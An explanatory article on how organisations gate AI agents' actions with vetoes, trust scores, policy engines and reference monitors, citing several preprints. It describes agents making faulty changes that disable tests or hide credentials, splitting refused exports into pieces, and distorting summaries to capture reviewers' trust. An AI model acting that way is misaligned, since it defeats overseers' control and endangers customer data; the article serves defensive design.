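Zabolotnii tested the rules on coding agents, where each action is a proposed change to a file. The main set has 174 constructed cases: 87 faulty changes and 87 matched harmless ones. The software should block 63 of the faulty changes, such as one that writes outside the permitted folders through a disguised path or one that hides a password in encoded text. The other 24 should go to a person for review, mostly because they quietly disable tests. An earlier version of the preprint reported 280 cases, but most were near-copies of each other, so Zabolotnii rebuilt the set.

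A third rule, for comparison, checks only whether the declared file path is permitted and whether the change is well formed.

| | Should block, but admitted (of 63) | Should review, but admitted (of 24) | Harmless, but refused (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, vendor's example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, best settings in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Path and format check only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

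The third row shows that the scores' poor results in the second row came from the settings. The tuned sum made the same decision as the gates in every case, including the same two mistaken refusals. Zabolotnii tried the vendor's three weights in all six orders with 19 thresholds, making 114 combinations. Thirty of them matched the gates in every case, namely the five lowest thresholds (up to 0.25) in each of the six orders, as the proof predicts. The share that matched, about a quarter, depends on which thresholds the experimenter includes, so it doesn't indicate how many real scoring systems are set safely.

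The zeros in the first row may overstate how well the gates work, because they come from cases that had already been used to improve the gates. On the first run, the gates admitted seven of the 24 changes that needed review. Zabolotnii then improved the gates and ran the same cases again.

A second set of 124 cases, which an OpenAI coding model wrote without access to the gates or the earlier cases, provided a fairer test. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 faulty changes, and the tuned score admitted the same 35. The vendor's settings admitted 78.

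Nineteen of those 35 misses are arguable. Eleven contained obvious dummy passwords, which the scanner is designed to ignore, six weakened a test in a way the gates were not meant to catch, and two got through because of a fault in the test setup. That leaves 16 genuine misses out of 62, about 26 per cent, including credentials split across several lines and tests switched off through a configuration file. No detector flagged these changes, so the way the software combined the detectors' results made no difference. An organisation that replaces its score with vetoes but keeps the same poor detectors will miss the same attacks.

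Two smaller tests cover what happens over several steps. In the first, Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences by hand, each with an expected outcome. The full contract got all 18 right. A version that looked only at the current gates got 12, one that kept accepting checks and approvals after the facts or the policy had changed got 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. So a plain list of vetoes isn't enough when an earlier approval may no longer apply. However, these sequences test whether the program follows its own specification, and don't measure how often such situations arise.

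The second test used 24 invented episodes of merging code into a protected branch, with 72 attempted actions in total. Two language-model judges labelled every attempt and agreed on all of them. The contract matched all 72 labels, but a separately written program that followed the same policy did too, so the test showed no advantage for the contract's design.

Zabolotnii acknowledges several limits. The author chose the gates, and there is no outside standard to confirm that they are the right ones. The tests cover only synthetic software tasks and don't measure what is lost when the gates refuse harmless work. The original gate software is private, so nobody else can rerun the main experiment. The proof doesn't cover continuous or noisy signals. It is sound under its assumptions, though, and is a better reason to keep vetoes out of a weighted sum than the 56 out of 63 result, which mostly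 reflects one set of example weights.

### Checking feasibility before scoring

If the score can't be trusted to carry the veto, the natural alternative is to decide first which actions are permissible and use the score only among those. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, write this order into their mathematics. Their preprint, from engineers at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania, defines eleven kinds of failure, including an unauthorised role, a forbidden class of data, a missing approval and an incomplete audit record. Each is 1 if it occurs at a given step and 0 if it doesn't. The failure score adds them up over the whole task:

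F = sum over all steps of (w₁ × identity failure + w₂ × role failure + … + w₁₁ × audit failure)

This formula is additive, like the one that caused the trouble in the export example, but Tripathi and colleagues limit how it can be used. Under hard policies every failure term must be zero, and a system that scores risk may use the weighted sum "only after hard feasibility has been checked". The failures need to be checked individually because the definition permits a weight of zero. A failure with zero weight would add nothing to F, so a system that looked only at the total would miss it.

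For a single action, they define the admissible set as

admissible = {actions that pass every hard check and whose estimated risk is no higher than a ceiling}

The hard checks cover authority, tools, data, budget, approval and evidence, along with a rule against spending the budget without producing usable output. The risk estimate is the sum, across all threats, of each threat's likelihood times its impact times the exposure that remains after existing controls. A high estimate can remove an action that passed all the hard checks, but a low estimate can't restore an action that failed one.

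The software then chooses the admissible action with the best balance of usefulness, risk and cost:

usefulness − λ × risk − γ × cost

where λ and γ set how much risk and cost matter. Suppose the flagged employee wants to know which regions are losing customers. Her agent could export the full dataset, produce a table of regional totals, or ask the legal department to approve the export. The export may well be the most useful of the three, but it never enters the comparison. The score chooses between the other two, and the employee may still get what she needs.

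Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose the same order for choosing which of several agents or services should handle a task. Their design first rejects any provider that lacks authorisation, would store data in the wrong country or falls below a minimum level of trust. It may then rank the rest by reliability, speed, cost and similar factors. A low trust score can therefore act as a veto too. Their proposal is an architecture on paper, and they report no measurements.

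Tripathi and colleagues also mark out what such a design can't promise. They put an upper limit on the chance of allowing an unsafe action:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(the facts are wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

Their mathematics deals with the second term. Suppose that 2 per cent of requests reach the engine with the wrong risk status, and that the engine makes a mistake on 0.1 per cent of the rest. The limit is then 2.1 per cent, and a perfect engine would lower it only to 2 per cent. In their evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8 per cent of the events that broke policy, while agents still completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. Interventions include asking for approval and restricting the action as well as refusing it, so the software may have refused a smaller share of violations outright.

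### Precedence in XACML and Cedar

A company that buys a policy engine has to express "veto first" in the terms the engine provides. In XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, each rule returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or, after an error, Indeterminate. The policy's author picks a combining algorithm that merges these results into one decision.

Suppose the company writes two rules. The first permits exports for sales staff if T is above 0.7, and the second is the export veto. The table shows what each algorithm returns for a request with T at 0.88 when the employee is flagged, and when her status is missing and the veto ends in an error.

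| Combining algorithm | Employee flagged | Risk status missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |
| First-applicable, veto listed first | Deny | Indeterminate |
| First-applicable, permission listed first | Permit | Permit |

Under "deny-unless-permit", a single Permit overrides the veto, despite the strict-sounding name. "Permit-unless-deny" applies the veto but ignores it if the veto check fails. Deny-overrides is the best fit, but it can return Indeterminate instead of Deny, and the enforcement point must not treat that as permission.

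OASIS recommends deny-unless-permit for the top level of a policy because it always returns either Permit or Deny. The company can put both rules in an inner policy that uses deny-overrides, then make that policy the only item in an outer policy that uses deny-unless-permit. If the status is missing, the inner policy returns Indeterminate, and the outer policy returns Deny because there is no Permit.

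Deny-overrides may evaluate rules in any order and stop at the first Deny. If the rules carry duties, such as notifying the security chief, and two of them would both refuse, the duties attached to the result can vary with the order. A version called ordered-deny-overrides evaluates them in a fixed order.

Cedar offers no choice of algorithm. A "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy, and Cedar also denies the request if neither applies. In the documentation's example, Jane asks to see Kevin's holiday photo. One policy names Jane and lets her do anything with that photo. Another forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private". This photo has that tag, so Cedar refuses her request even though the permission is more specific. Cedar's designers wanted people to be able to understand a "forbid" policy without reading the permissions, including any written later.

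Leaving out the legal department's exception, the company could write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"export",
        resource in DataClass::"customer")
when { context.role == "sales" && context.trust_score > 70 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"export",
        resource in DataClass::"customer")
unless { ["none", "low"].contains(context.insider_risk) };
```

The minimum trust score, here a whole number out of 100, belongs in the same "permit" rule as the requirement that the user work in sales. If the company wrote one "permit" for sales staff and another for scores above 70, meeting either would be enough, so an agent scoring 20 could export data for anyone in sales.

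If the permission also tests `context.insider_risk`, a missing status no longer lets the export through, because Cedar skips both the permission and the veto and denies the export by default.

Products built on Cedar can add their own layers. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service based on Cedar in which a "forbid" wins "under the configured evaluation priority". A company should therefore check the precedence in the product it runs as well as in the Cedar language.

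### How *Agentao* orders its checks

The order of checks does the same job in *Agentao*, which has no combining algorithm to configure. It sends every tool call through six steps:

1. Deny the call if it breaks a built-in safety rule.
2. Deny it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if it matches any prohibition set for this particular run.
4. Otherwise, apply the first matching rule from the host, the application in which the agent runs.
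5. If none matches, apply the first matching rule for the current permission mode.
6. If none matches there either, ask for confirmation when the tool requires it, and allow the call when it doesn't.

The effect of the export veto therefore depends on where the company puts it. The first of the host's rules to match decides the outcome, so a general permission for sales exports listed above the veto would cancel it. Step 3 contains only prohibitions, so no permission can come before the veto there.

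None of these six steps uses a trust score. The company could add one through a plugin that runs before each tool call. According to the preprint, such plugins can deny an action, turn an allowed action into a request for confirmation, or add restrictions. A low score could make the outcome stricter, but since the preprint mentions no way for a plugin to lift a denial, a high score couldn't make it more lenient.

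*Agentao* does use a weighted score to choose which stored memories to show the model. It adds points for matching tags, titles, keywords and recent dates, and subtracts points for stale entries. Letting other matches make up for a missing one is reasonable here, because a memory with no matching tag may still be the most relevant.

### Where scores do better than vetoes

Permission decisions are sometimes like this too, when the evidence is many weak signs. Suppose the company monitors 20 minor warning signs, such as an unusual hour or an unfamiliar file format. Each appears in 2 per cent of harmless requests and 25 per cent of harmful ones, independently of the others. The company could make every sign a veto, or it could give each sign one point and refuse any request that scores three or more.

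| | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Each sign is a veto | 99.7% | 33% |
| Refuse at three or more signs | 91% | 0.7% |

With these invented numbers, 20 vetoes stop a third of all honest work. The score detects somewhat less but reduces false refusals almost fiftyfold. Real warning signs tend to occur together, which would weaken this result, but false alarms still accumulate as vetoes are added. An organisation can therefore use only a few vetoes, and each needs a stronger justification than a modest statistical association.

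Vetoes also create abrupt cutoffs. Suppose the company forbids agents to export more than 1,000 customer records without approval. The rule allows an export of 1,000 records but blocks one of 1,001, although the extra record adds almost no harm. Anyone who knows the limit can get around it by requesting 1,000 records several times. A score in which risk grows with the number of records would treat exports of 1,000 and 1,001 almost identically, and if it included recent exports, it would also reflect the repeated requests.

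But once the company compares that score with a threshold, a small difference in the score can also turn an approval into a refusal. This cutoff is harder to see than a veto's because the employee doesn't know which combination of facts gave her a score of 0.69. With a veto, the company can tell her which condition failed, and she can correct the record if it is wrong or ask the right person for an exception.

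A band between "allow" and "deny" makes the change from one to the other less abrupt. The company could keep the prohibition for "elevated" status and send exports to a reviewer when the status is "low" and T is below 0.9. For unflagged staff, it could do the same for exports of between 1,000 and 10,000 records. The score would then determine how much scrutiny a request gets where the policy leaves room for judgement, but it would not affect the flagged employee's export.

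## How vetoes and trust scores affect each other over time

Suppose the security team flags the employee by mistake and takes a week to notice. During that week she asks the agent for five exports, and the export rule blocks all five. Once the team clears her flag, her exports work again. But the agent's log still contains five blocked actions, and the company has to decide whether they should count against the agent's trust score.

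### Whether a block should lower the score

The agent's history score comes from the beta estimate, which turned eighteen clean tasks into 19/20, or 0.95. If the software counts each block as a failure, the score drops to:

(18 + 1) / (18 + 5 + 2) = 19/25 = 0.76

The agent then needs 95 clean tasks to get back to 0.95, since (19 + 95) / (25 + 95) = 0.95. That is more than five times its reviewed record. If a person reviews only one task in ten, the agent has to complete about 950 tasks to have 95 reviewed.

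The lower score also affects colleagues who were not flagged. T for one of their exports falls from 0.98 to 0.90, and a sixth block would bring it to 0.89. If the company has a person check every export that scores below 0.9, that person would then have to check the whole sales team's exports because of a mistake about one employee.

Each of these three designs could turn a wrong entry about a person into a restriction on the agent. In Quadri's KYA package, six blocks in quick succession would lower a new agent's score from 50 to 38, low enough to count as risky. Microsoft's agent-risk detections include failed attempts to reach resources the agent isn't authorised to use. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) lists repeated policy denials among the signals that should move an agent into a restricted state.

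To decide whether a block should count towards an agent's trust score, the company can ask whether the rule would also have blocked a perfectly reliable agent that received the same request. In the export case it would have, because no agent could see the flag and the request was otherwise normal. Reliable and unreliable agents were equally likely to be blocked, so the company has no reason to change its estimate of this agent's reliability.

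| What happened | Cause | What to record | Effect on the agent's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls a tool that isn't on its approved list | The agent's conduct | The call, the rule and the agent's version | One failure |
| The employee's flag triggers the export rule | The organisation's circumstances | The rule, the flag, who set it and when | No change |
| The engine can't find the employee's status | A fault in the lookup | The missing field and the system that should supply it | No change |
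| After a refusal, the agent emails the same data out in pieces | The agent's conduct | Both attempts and the link between them | One failure |

"No change" means the block counts as neither a success nor a failure, so the history score stays at 0.95. The last row differs from the second because in the last row the agent has already received a refusal stating that the company forbids the export. An agent that repeats a refused call 200 times in a minute has also gone wrong, but five attempts in a week may only mean that the employee asked five times.

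The employee's own rating needs the same care, because Microsoft's software extends a risk level if she meets the conditions for it again while she has it. If the company counted blocked exports towards those conditions, a mistaken flag could lead to blocks that keep extending her risk level.

A cruder remedy is to count related blocks only once. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026), an Ericsson preprint, does this for the tools that agents call in mobile networks, scoring the tools rather than the agents. If one action triggers several penalties on the same equipment within 60 seconds, the paper's software can apply only the largest. A company could group blocks by the flag that caused them, so that the five exports counted as one failure. History would then fall to 19/21, or about 0.90, and the agent would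 need 19 clean tasks to recover instead of 95. The agent would still be penalised, though it did nothing to deserve it.

Wrong penalties can also spread. In the Ericsson design, when a tool loses trust, every tool that depends on it loses half as many points, and the penalty halves again at each further step, up to three steps. If a tool loses 18 points, each tool that directly depends on it loses 9, even though nothing went wrong in that tool. Sharma and colleagues do record whether each loss of trust came from an anomaly, a policy breach, an operator's action or a penalty passed on from another tool.

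Recording reasons also lets the company undo mistakes. With the beta estimate, the company can subtract the five failures once it learns that the flag was wrong. If the software keeps only a running average, removing the five blocks requires replaying every later result, so the software should store the individual events as well as the score.

### When a low score creates a veto

Failures that do reflect the agent's conduct may justify restricting the agent as well as lowering its score. A rule applied to one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Sharma and Shah give the examples of data leaking in small amounts and security settings weakening step by step. A trust score can accumulate evidence of such harm. When the score falls below a threshold, the software can put the agent into a restricted state, and a rule can forbid certain actions to any agent in that state.

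Sharma and Shah suggest four states for an agent: normal, restricted, quarantined and reviewed. They prefer named states to what they call "opaque trust scores" because an operator can understand and audit a state more easily than a number. Their paper proposes an architecture and does not specify how many denials should change an agent's state. To avoid punishing an agent for a mistaken flag, a company would have to count only the denials that reflect the agent's conduct. It could identify those denials from the reason codes that the design attaches to every decision.

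Sharma and colleagues give actual numbers, which they describe as illustrative. Each tool starts with a score of 100 and loses points for such things as unusual recommendations, harm to network performance and access outside its declared scope. After a learning period of at least seven days, it moves between four states:

| State | What the tool may do | How it falls into this state | How it moves back up |
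|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Everything | | |
| Monitored | Everything, under closer monitoring | Score below 70 | Score of at least 80 and 14 days without an anomaly |
| Restricted | Read only | Score below 50, after 24 hours in Monitored | Score of at least 70 and an operator's approval |
| Revoked | Nothing | Score below 20, after 4 hours in Restricted | An operator's approval, once someone has fixed the cause |

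A tool leaves the Trusted state when its score falls below 70 and can't return until the score reaches 80. Suppose its score on five successive days is 72, 69, 71, 68 and 73. With a single threshold of 70, the tool would change state four times. With separate thresholds, it changes only once, moving to Monitored on the second day. Engineers call this use of two thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to stop a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

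Each state has a minimum time, called a dwell time, to deal with short dips in the trust score. If a fault pushes a Monitored tool's score below 50 for an hour, the score recovers before the 24-hour dwell time ends and the software cancels the restriction.

Dwell times make the design slow to respond in an emergency. If a Trusted tool's score falls from 80 to 10, the tool moves only to Monitored, where it keeps all its powers for another 24 hours. It can't reach Revoked through its score in less than 28 hours. A critical violation triggers immediate revocation only during the learning period. Sharma and colleagues chose this design deliberately, so that one bad event can't skip the intermediate steps, but an agent can export a customer dataset in seconds. For exports, a company would do better to apply restrictions at once and delay only their removal. It should also keep the employee's flag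 out of the score, so that the export veto takes effect as soon as the security team sets the flag.

When an operator edits the thresholds, the software immediately re-evaluates every tool they cover and ignores the dwell times, because a person has made a deliberate decision. If the operator raises the restriction threshold from 50 to 70, as Sharma and colleagues suggest for safety-critical services, a Monitored tool with a score of 65 becomes read-only at once. If automatic recovery is on, an edit can also lift restrictions on many tools at once without anyone having looked at each tool. For example, if the operator lowers the monitoring threshold from 70 to 60, a Restricted tool with a score of 62 returns to Monitored and can write again.

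The preprint claims to prove that every tool ends up in the state that matches its score, but the proof fails for a Trusted tool with a score of 75. The formula assigns that tool to Monitored, while the re-evaluation procedure leaves it in Trusted. This happens because the thresholds for entering and leaving Trusted are different, so a tool at 75 can be in either state, depending on its previous one. The software must therefore store the state as well as the score, and an auditor needs both to check a decision.

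After a first revocation, a tool must complete at least seven days of observation before it can return, and each further revocation doubles that period, up to 56 days. A company that used this rule for agents should not count revocations that turned out to be based on a mistaken flag. Otherwise, an agent could face 28 days of observation after three errors by the security team.

A new restriction stops only later actions, so Sharma and colleagues also review what the agent did in the previous 72 hours. In their worked example, a tool that adjusts mobile antennas made 847 changes to 12 cells in that time, and the software traces them to three network services that may need repair. For the sales agent, the equivalent would be a list of everything it exported in the three days before its restriction.

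### Trust updates in Governance-as-a-Service

Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary (2025), in *Governance-as-a-Service*, combine blocking and scoring in one system and test it in simulations. Their software sits between agents and the outside world and checks each proposed action against three types of rule. Violating a coercive rule leads to a block, violating a normative rule leads to a warning, and mimetic rules encourage agents to copy good practice. After every action, the software updates the agent's trust factor. The main text gives this formula:

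trust = a(1 − C/n) + b(1 − W/n) + c(1 − M/n) − d × S

C, W and M are the numbers of coercive, normative and mimetic violations, and n is the number of actions. S adds up the severity of past violations and gives recent ones more weight. The letters a to d are weights that the organisation chooses. The appendix gives a different formula (without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

trust = 1 − (aC + bW + cM + dS) / n

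A single violation can lower trust much more under the first formula than under the second, because only the second divides severity by the number of actions. Take an agent with 100 actions that has just committed its first violation, of a coercive rule with severity 0.9. With the weights that Gaurav and colleagues recommend for trading (0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6), the first formula lowers the agent's trust by 0.55, from 1.5 to 0.95. The second lowers it by 0.014, from 1 to about 0.99.

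In the trading simulation, language models proposed daily trades based on historical market data. Coercive rules forbade short selling, buying with less than $500 in cash, and holding more than 5 per cent of the portfolio's value in one position. Gaurav and colleagues ran the simulation without enforcement, with enforcement, and with enforcement against trades that deliberately broke the rules.

| | No enforcement | Enforcement | Enforcement, with rule-breaking trades added |
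|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0 | 33 | 693 |
| Allowed with a warning | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Allowed | All | 9 | 7 |
| Mean trust | 0.727 | 0.673 | 0.639 |

The blocks worked but barely lowered the trust factor. The share of blocked trades rose from zero to 79 per cent and then to 98 per cent, while mean trust fell by less than 0.09. Judging by these averages, a company that restricted agents with trust below 0.5 might never have restricted any of them. A second simulation, in which agents wrote essays on controversial topics, produced mean trust scores of up to 2.275, although the appendix gives the range as 0 to 1.

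Gaurav and colleagues also compared their system with a keyword filter, OpenAI's moderation service and a specially trained model. Their system did best, with 95 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall, which they partly attribute to its memory of past violations. They did not test it without the trust factor, so the comparison can't show how much the trust factor contributed.

The agents ran on Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1, which date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The number of violations is therefore weak evidence about agents in late 2026, but the mismatch between the formulas doesn't depend on the model.

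The trading agents based their proposals on market data and the state of their own portfolios, so a blocked trade reflects on the agent that proposed it. The sales agent can't see the employee's flag, so a company that copied either formula would have to leave blocks caused by the flag out of C.

### Whether a high score may lift a veto

Gaurav and colleagues give two answers to this question. The main text says that violating a coercive rule leads to a block "regardless of the trust factor". In the appendix's decision table, a violation leads to a block only for agents with medium or low trust. An agent with high trust receives a warning and loses some trust. If the company followed the table, the flagged employee's export could run because her agent has a good record. The agent would lose some trust only after she had the data.

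The safer design allows a low trust score to tighten control over an agent but doesn't allow a high score to waive a required check. The "veto first, score second" method works this way.

One reason for the asymmetry is that the agent's score doesn't show whether the employee is an insider. In the company with 10,000 staff and 10 insiders, about 8 per cent of flags were right. If the agent's history rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance that the employee is an insider is still about 8 per cent. Too little control can also do harm that is harder to undo. When the company tightens control without need, it delays some work and can reverse the decision the next day, but it can't recall a customer list that has leaked because control was too loose.

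The asymmetry also removes an incentive to manipulate the score. If a high score could lift vetoes, a thief would have reason to spend months sending the agent harmless requests to build up its record before attempting a theft. Under the asymmetric rule, a better record doesn't help the thief get past a veto. Someone could still cause disruption by tricking the agent into attempting forbidden actions until its score fell and the company restricted it, so there needs to be a quick way to appeal low-trust restrictions.

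Tripathi and colleagues treat risk estimates in the same asymmetric way, and they allow the weighted total of failures to feed into those estimates.

The argument against this asymmetry is that rigid vetoes make no use of what the company has learned about its agents. Suppose a rule, written when an agent was new, requires a person to approve every export of more than 1,000 records. The agent now makes 200 such exports a month, and each review takes ten minutes, so reviews take about 33 hours a month. After 1,000 reviewed exports without an error, reviewers are unlikely to find one and may have stopped reading carefully. Careful checks on a random tenth of the exports might catch more mistakes than inattentive checks on all of them.

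*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a blog post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes that agents earn autonomy by rising through four levels. An "Intern" can only read and report, a "Junior" recommends actions for approval, a "Senior" acts and notifies people afterwards, and a "Principal" works independently within its area. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior before moving up from each level. The post describes an unnamed healthcare IT team that approved more than 95 per cent of its agent's recommendations without changes and found that work sped up. The post also advertises paid help with the framework, so the example is weak evidence.

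Even in this scheme, a good record can't make up for a failed check. An agent must pass five gates for each promotion: performance, security tests, business value, a clean incident record and sign-off by the responsible people. An agent with 99.9 per cent accuracy can't become a Principal without the risk committee's approval, and a significant incident demotes a Principal automatically.

The objection is right about checks that exist because the company doubts the agent's reliability. Good evidence of reliability resolves that doubt, so the company should write an exception for it into the rule. For example, the rule could require approval for exports of more than 1,000 records "unless the agent has completed at least 500 reviewed exports with no failure in the last 90 days". An agent with that record is exempt under a condition the rule's owner chose in advance, so no score has to override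 the rule. The veto for flagged employees exists because the company doubts the employee, so no amount of good work by the agent can justify the same exception.

### Fewer interventions, for good reasons or bad

An exception like that treats reviewers' approvals as evidence, but they are evidence only if the reviewers could see what they were approving. Clark (2026) gives a theoretical account of this difference in *The Veto Variable*. He uses "veto" to mean people's power to stop an AI system or change its goal, and considers why they might come to use it less often. He calls the decline trust if people have an accurate view of the system's conduct, remain fully able to intervene and conclude that they rarely need to. He calls it capture if the system has degraded their information, their options or their ability to coordinate.

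Suppose two reviewers at the company each used to check every export and now check one in ten. The first opened the files, compared them with the requests and found no errors. The second read the agent's summaries, which left out where the files were going. The two reviewers now intervene equally rarely and have given the agent the same score.

Clark separates the two cases by whether the agent influences the reviewer through its conduct, which the reviewer then observes, or by altering the observation directly. The test is whether the agent's best strategy would become less successful if someone forced the reports to be truthful. If it would, the agent had something to gain from distorting the reports. Otherwise, the agent was relying only on its conduct.

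The argument is about agents that pursue a fixed goal and see no value in being corrected, and Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such agents are. But the second reviewer's problem can arise even if a company's sales agent has no such goal, because a badly designed summary template could also leave out the destination and make the score just as unreliable.

Clark says that overseers can't distinguish trust from capture by watching the agent's behaviour. The company can still test the agent's reports against a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the export tool's own log. If the agent's summaries were wrong about 5 per cent of exports, comparing 60 random summaries with the log would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one error. This check works only while reviewers can recognise a harmful export from the full record. Clark notes that people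 who can no longer judge the conduct in front of them can't give informed trust, even if nobody has deceived them. The company should not count approvals from such reviewers as successes in the agent's history.

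## Enforcing the veto at the point of action and through delegation

A veto protects the customer data only if software applies it before the export tool runs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that instructions to the model make forbidden actions less likely but don't rule them out. If the model followed such an instruction 99.5 per cent of the time, about one in every 200 forbidden exports would still run. To follow it, the model would also need to know the employee's risk status, so the company would be putting a confidential flag into a conversation with that employee.

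An enforcement point outside the model avoids both problems because it looks up the status itself and compares recorded values. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint from a company that develops such a system, calls for a mandatory check between an agent's reasoning and its actions. Fatmi argues that identity systems establish who may act, but not whether a particular action should run. In the export case, the employee's account and the agent's credential are both valid, but the employee's company still wants to stop the export.

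### The reference monitor

In a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, James Anderson called this kind of check a "reference monitor". It sits between programs and the data they request, and decides whether to allow each access. The system must always invoke it, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

For tool calls, the first requirement means that the agent must be able to reach the export tool only through the enforcement point. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the tool's credential only to the enforcement point. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes enforced compliance, where no action can run without a check, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine itself and could skip the call. The paper also describes a product from Kyvvu, where two of its authors work.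 Agents using this product call the engine before each step, so it meets the first requirement only if the software around the model makes that call every time. If the engine is unavailable, the enforcement point has to refuse the tool call, so the company using the agents will need a backup engine to keep them working.

The second requirement rules out checks that run inside the agent's own code. An agent that can write programs could in principle change those checks, and the company could not update or audit them separately. AgenticRei, for example, keeps its rule engine outside the language model. The company also has to protect the data the rule uses. If the sales agent could edit the employee's risk status, it could get the export approved without changing the rule.

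The export rule easily meets the third requirement because it compares only a handful of recorded values, and a tester can work through the combinations. A check is much harder to verify if it relies on a language model to decide whether an email contains customer data. The company can keep the two separate by letting the language model add refusals but never cancel one made by the fixed rule.

### When the check runs

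Many organisations already check access when they issue an access token, as Entra does. A critical event can also trigger a new check, but Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* doesn't specify whether a new insider-risk level counts as such an event.

Suppose tokens last an hour. The agent gets one at 10:00, the security team flags the employee at 10:05, and the agent calls the export tool at 10:10. If the company checks only when it issues tokens, the export runs, because the employee had no flag at 10:00. A check at the tool call looks up her current status and blocks the export. The check at 10:00 also had less information, because the token request specified the resource but not how many records the agent would ask for.

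Even a check at every call can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. An agent may have permission to read customer data and to send email, and either action may be harmless on its own. The engine needs a record of earlier actions to catch the combination.

| When the company checks | What the check can use | When a new flag takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| When it issues a token | The token's subject and the resource | At the next token request |
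| At each tool call | Also the tool, its parameters and the current risk status | At the next tool call |
| Over the sequence of actions | Also earlier steps and what other agents have done | At the next tool call, including for data the agent has already read |

A company can use all three. The token check stops some requests early and with little overhead, and the later checks catch changes and combinations. If an outside agent service supplies only logs, the company can check only after the action, so it will detect a forbidden export too late to prevent it.

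### Policies on a sequence of actions

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* defines a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = probability that the next step breaks the policy

- A is the agent, with its registered details, such as its purpose and owner.
- P is the path, meaning the steps the agent has taken so far in this task.
- s is the step it proposes to take next, including the input but not the result, which doesn't exist yet.
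- Σ is a shared record of facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of step. The function must be deterministic so an auditor can later reproduce a decision.

The shared record matters most for information barriers. The paper's example is a financial institution with one agent on the advisory side and another on the trading side. Suppose the advisory agent is working on a merger:

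1. It asks to read the confidential merger file. Its job covers the file, so the engine allows the read and notes in Σ that this agent now holds merger data.
2. It asks the trading agent for a summary of the bank's position in one of the merging companies. On another day, the engine would allow this too.
3. The engine finds the merger note in Σ and sees that the new request involves the other side of the barrier. The policy returns 1, and the engine blocks the request.

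Either step would have been acceptable alone, but together they would have given one agent both sides' information. A check of the trading agent's own history would have found no problem, because that agent never opened the merger file.

The company could write a similar policy for exports that bars an agent from sending anything outside the company for a flagged employee once it has read customer data for her. This would stop the agent from emailing her list of the hundred largest customers to an outside address, without the engine having to examine the email's contents. But it would also stop the agent from emailing a hotel later in the same task to book her a room, because the engine tracks whether the agent has read the data but not whether the email contains any of it.

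An agent's path can run to thousands of steps, so the engine doesn't reread it each time. It keeps a short summary and updates it after every step. The summary includes details such as the most sensitive data the agent has read and whether a person has approved anything. The shared record is harder to keep current. In Kyvvu's product, updates can take a moment to reach every part of the system, and according to the paper, the engine may miss a violation when many agents act at once. For a strict barrier, the engine may have to wait until the record is up to date, which slows the agents down.

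The engine combines the policies' results as follows:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

If a veto returns 1, one of the factors is 0 and v is 1, whatever the other policies return. The other policies therefore can't outweigh the veto, provided the company blocks every action with a v of 1. Minor concerns also add up, so ten policies that each return 0.1 give a v of about 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Reading v as the probability of at least one violation also assumes that the policies fail independently. According to the paper, current scores indicate severity and aren't yet calibrated probabilities. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

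### When a flag arrives during a task

Suppose the employee asks the agent to save a working copy of some customer data in her folder, update 1,000 customer records, export the full dataset and email the file to a partner company. The agent has updated 400 records when the security team flags her. The veto stops the export, but somebody has to decide what happens to the rest of the task.

| Step | State when the flag arrives | Sensible response |
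|---|---|---|
| Save a working copy | Finished | Remove her access but keep the file for investigators |
| Update 1,000 records | 400 done | Pause, then have a person decide whether to finish or reverse the updates |
| Export the dataset | Authorised but not started | Stop |
| Email the file | Not started | Stop |

The half-finished update is the hardest case to settle. If the agent is changing prices, stopping at record 400 leaves some customers with new prices and others with old ones. Finishing would make the records consistent, but the updates come from someone under suspicion and might be harmful.

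The authorisation for the export shouldn't outlast the facts behind it. Fatmi ties each authorisation to one exact action, one version of the policy and a snapshot of the relevant state. If the policy or the state changes before the tool runs, the authorisation no longer matches and the action needs a new decision. The company should include only the facts that its rules test in the snapshot. Otherwise, an unrelated change, such as a new telephone number for the employee, could cancel a valid export.

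Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint from a security company, point out that reversing an action later does not change the fact that it happened. They recommend analysing each consequential part of a task separately, with its own commit point, the moment at which that part takes effect. An organisation can create more commit points in a large export by splitting it into batches. If an agent exports 100,000 records in ten calls of 10,000, the organisation can check each call before it starts, instead of checking once for the whole export. A flag that arrives during the third batch then stops the other seven. The organisation must still treat the 30,000 records in the first three batches as a possible leak, because deleting the file wouldn't show whether anyone had copied it.

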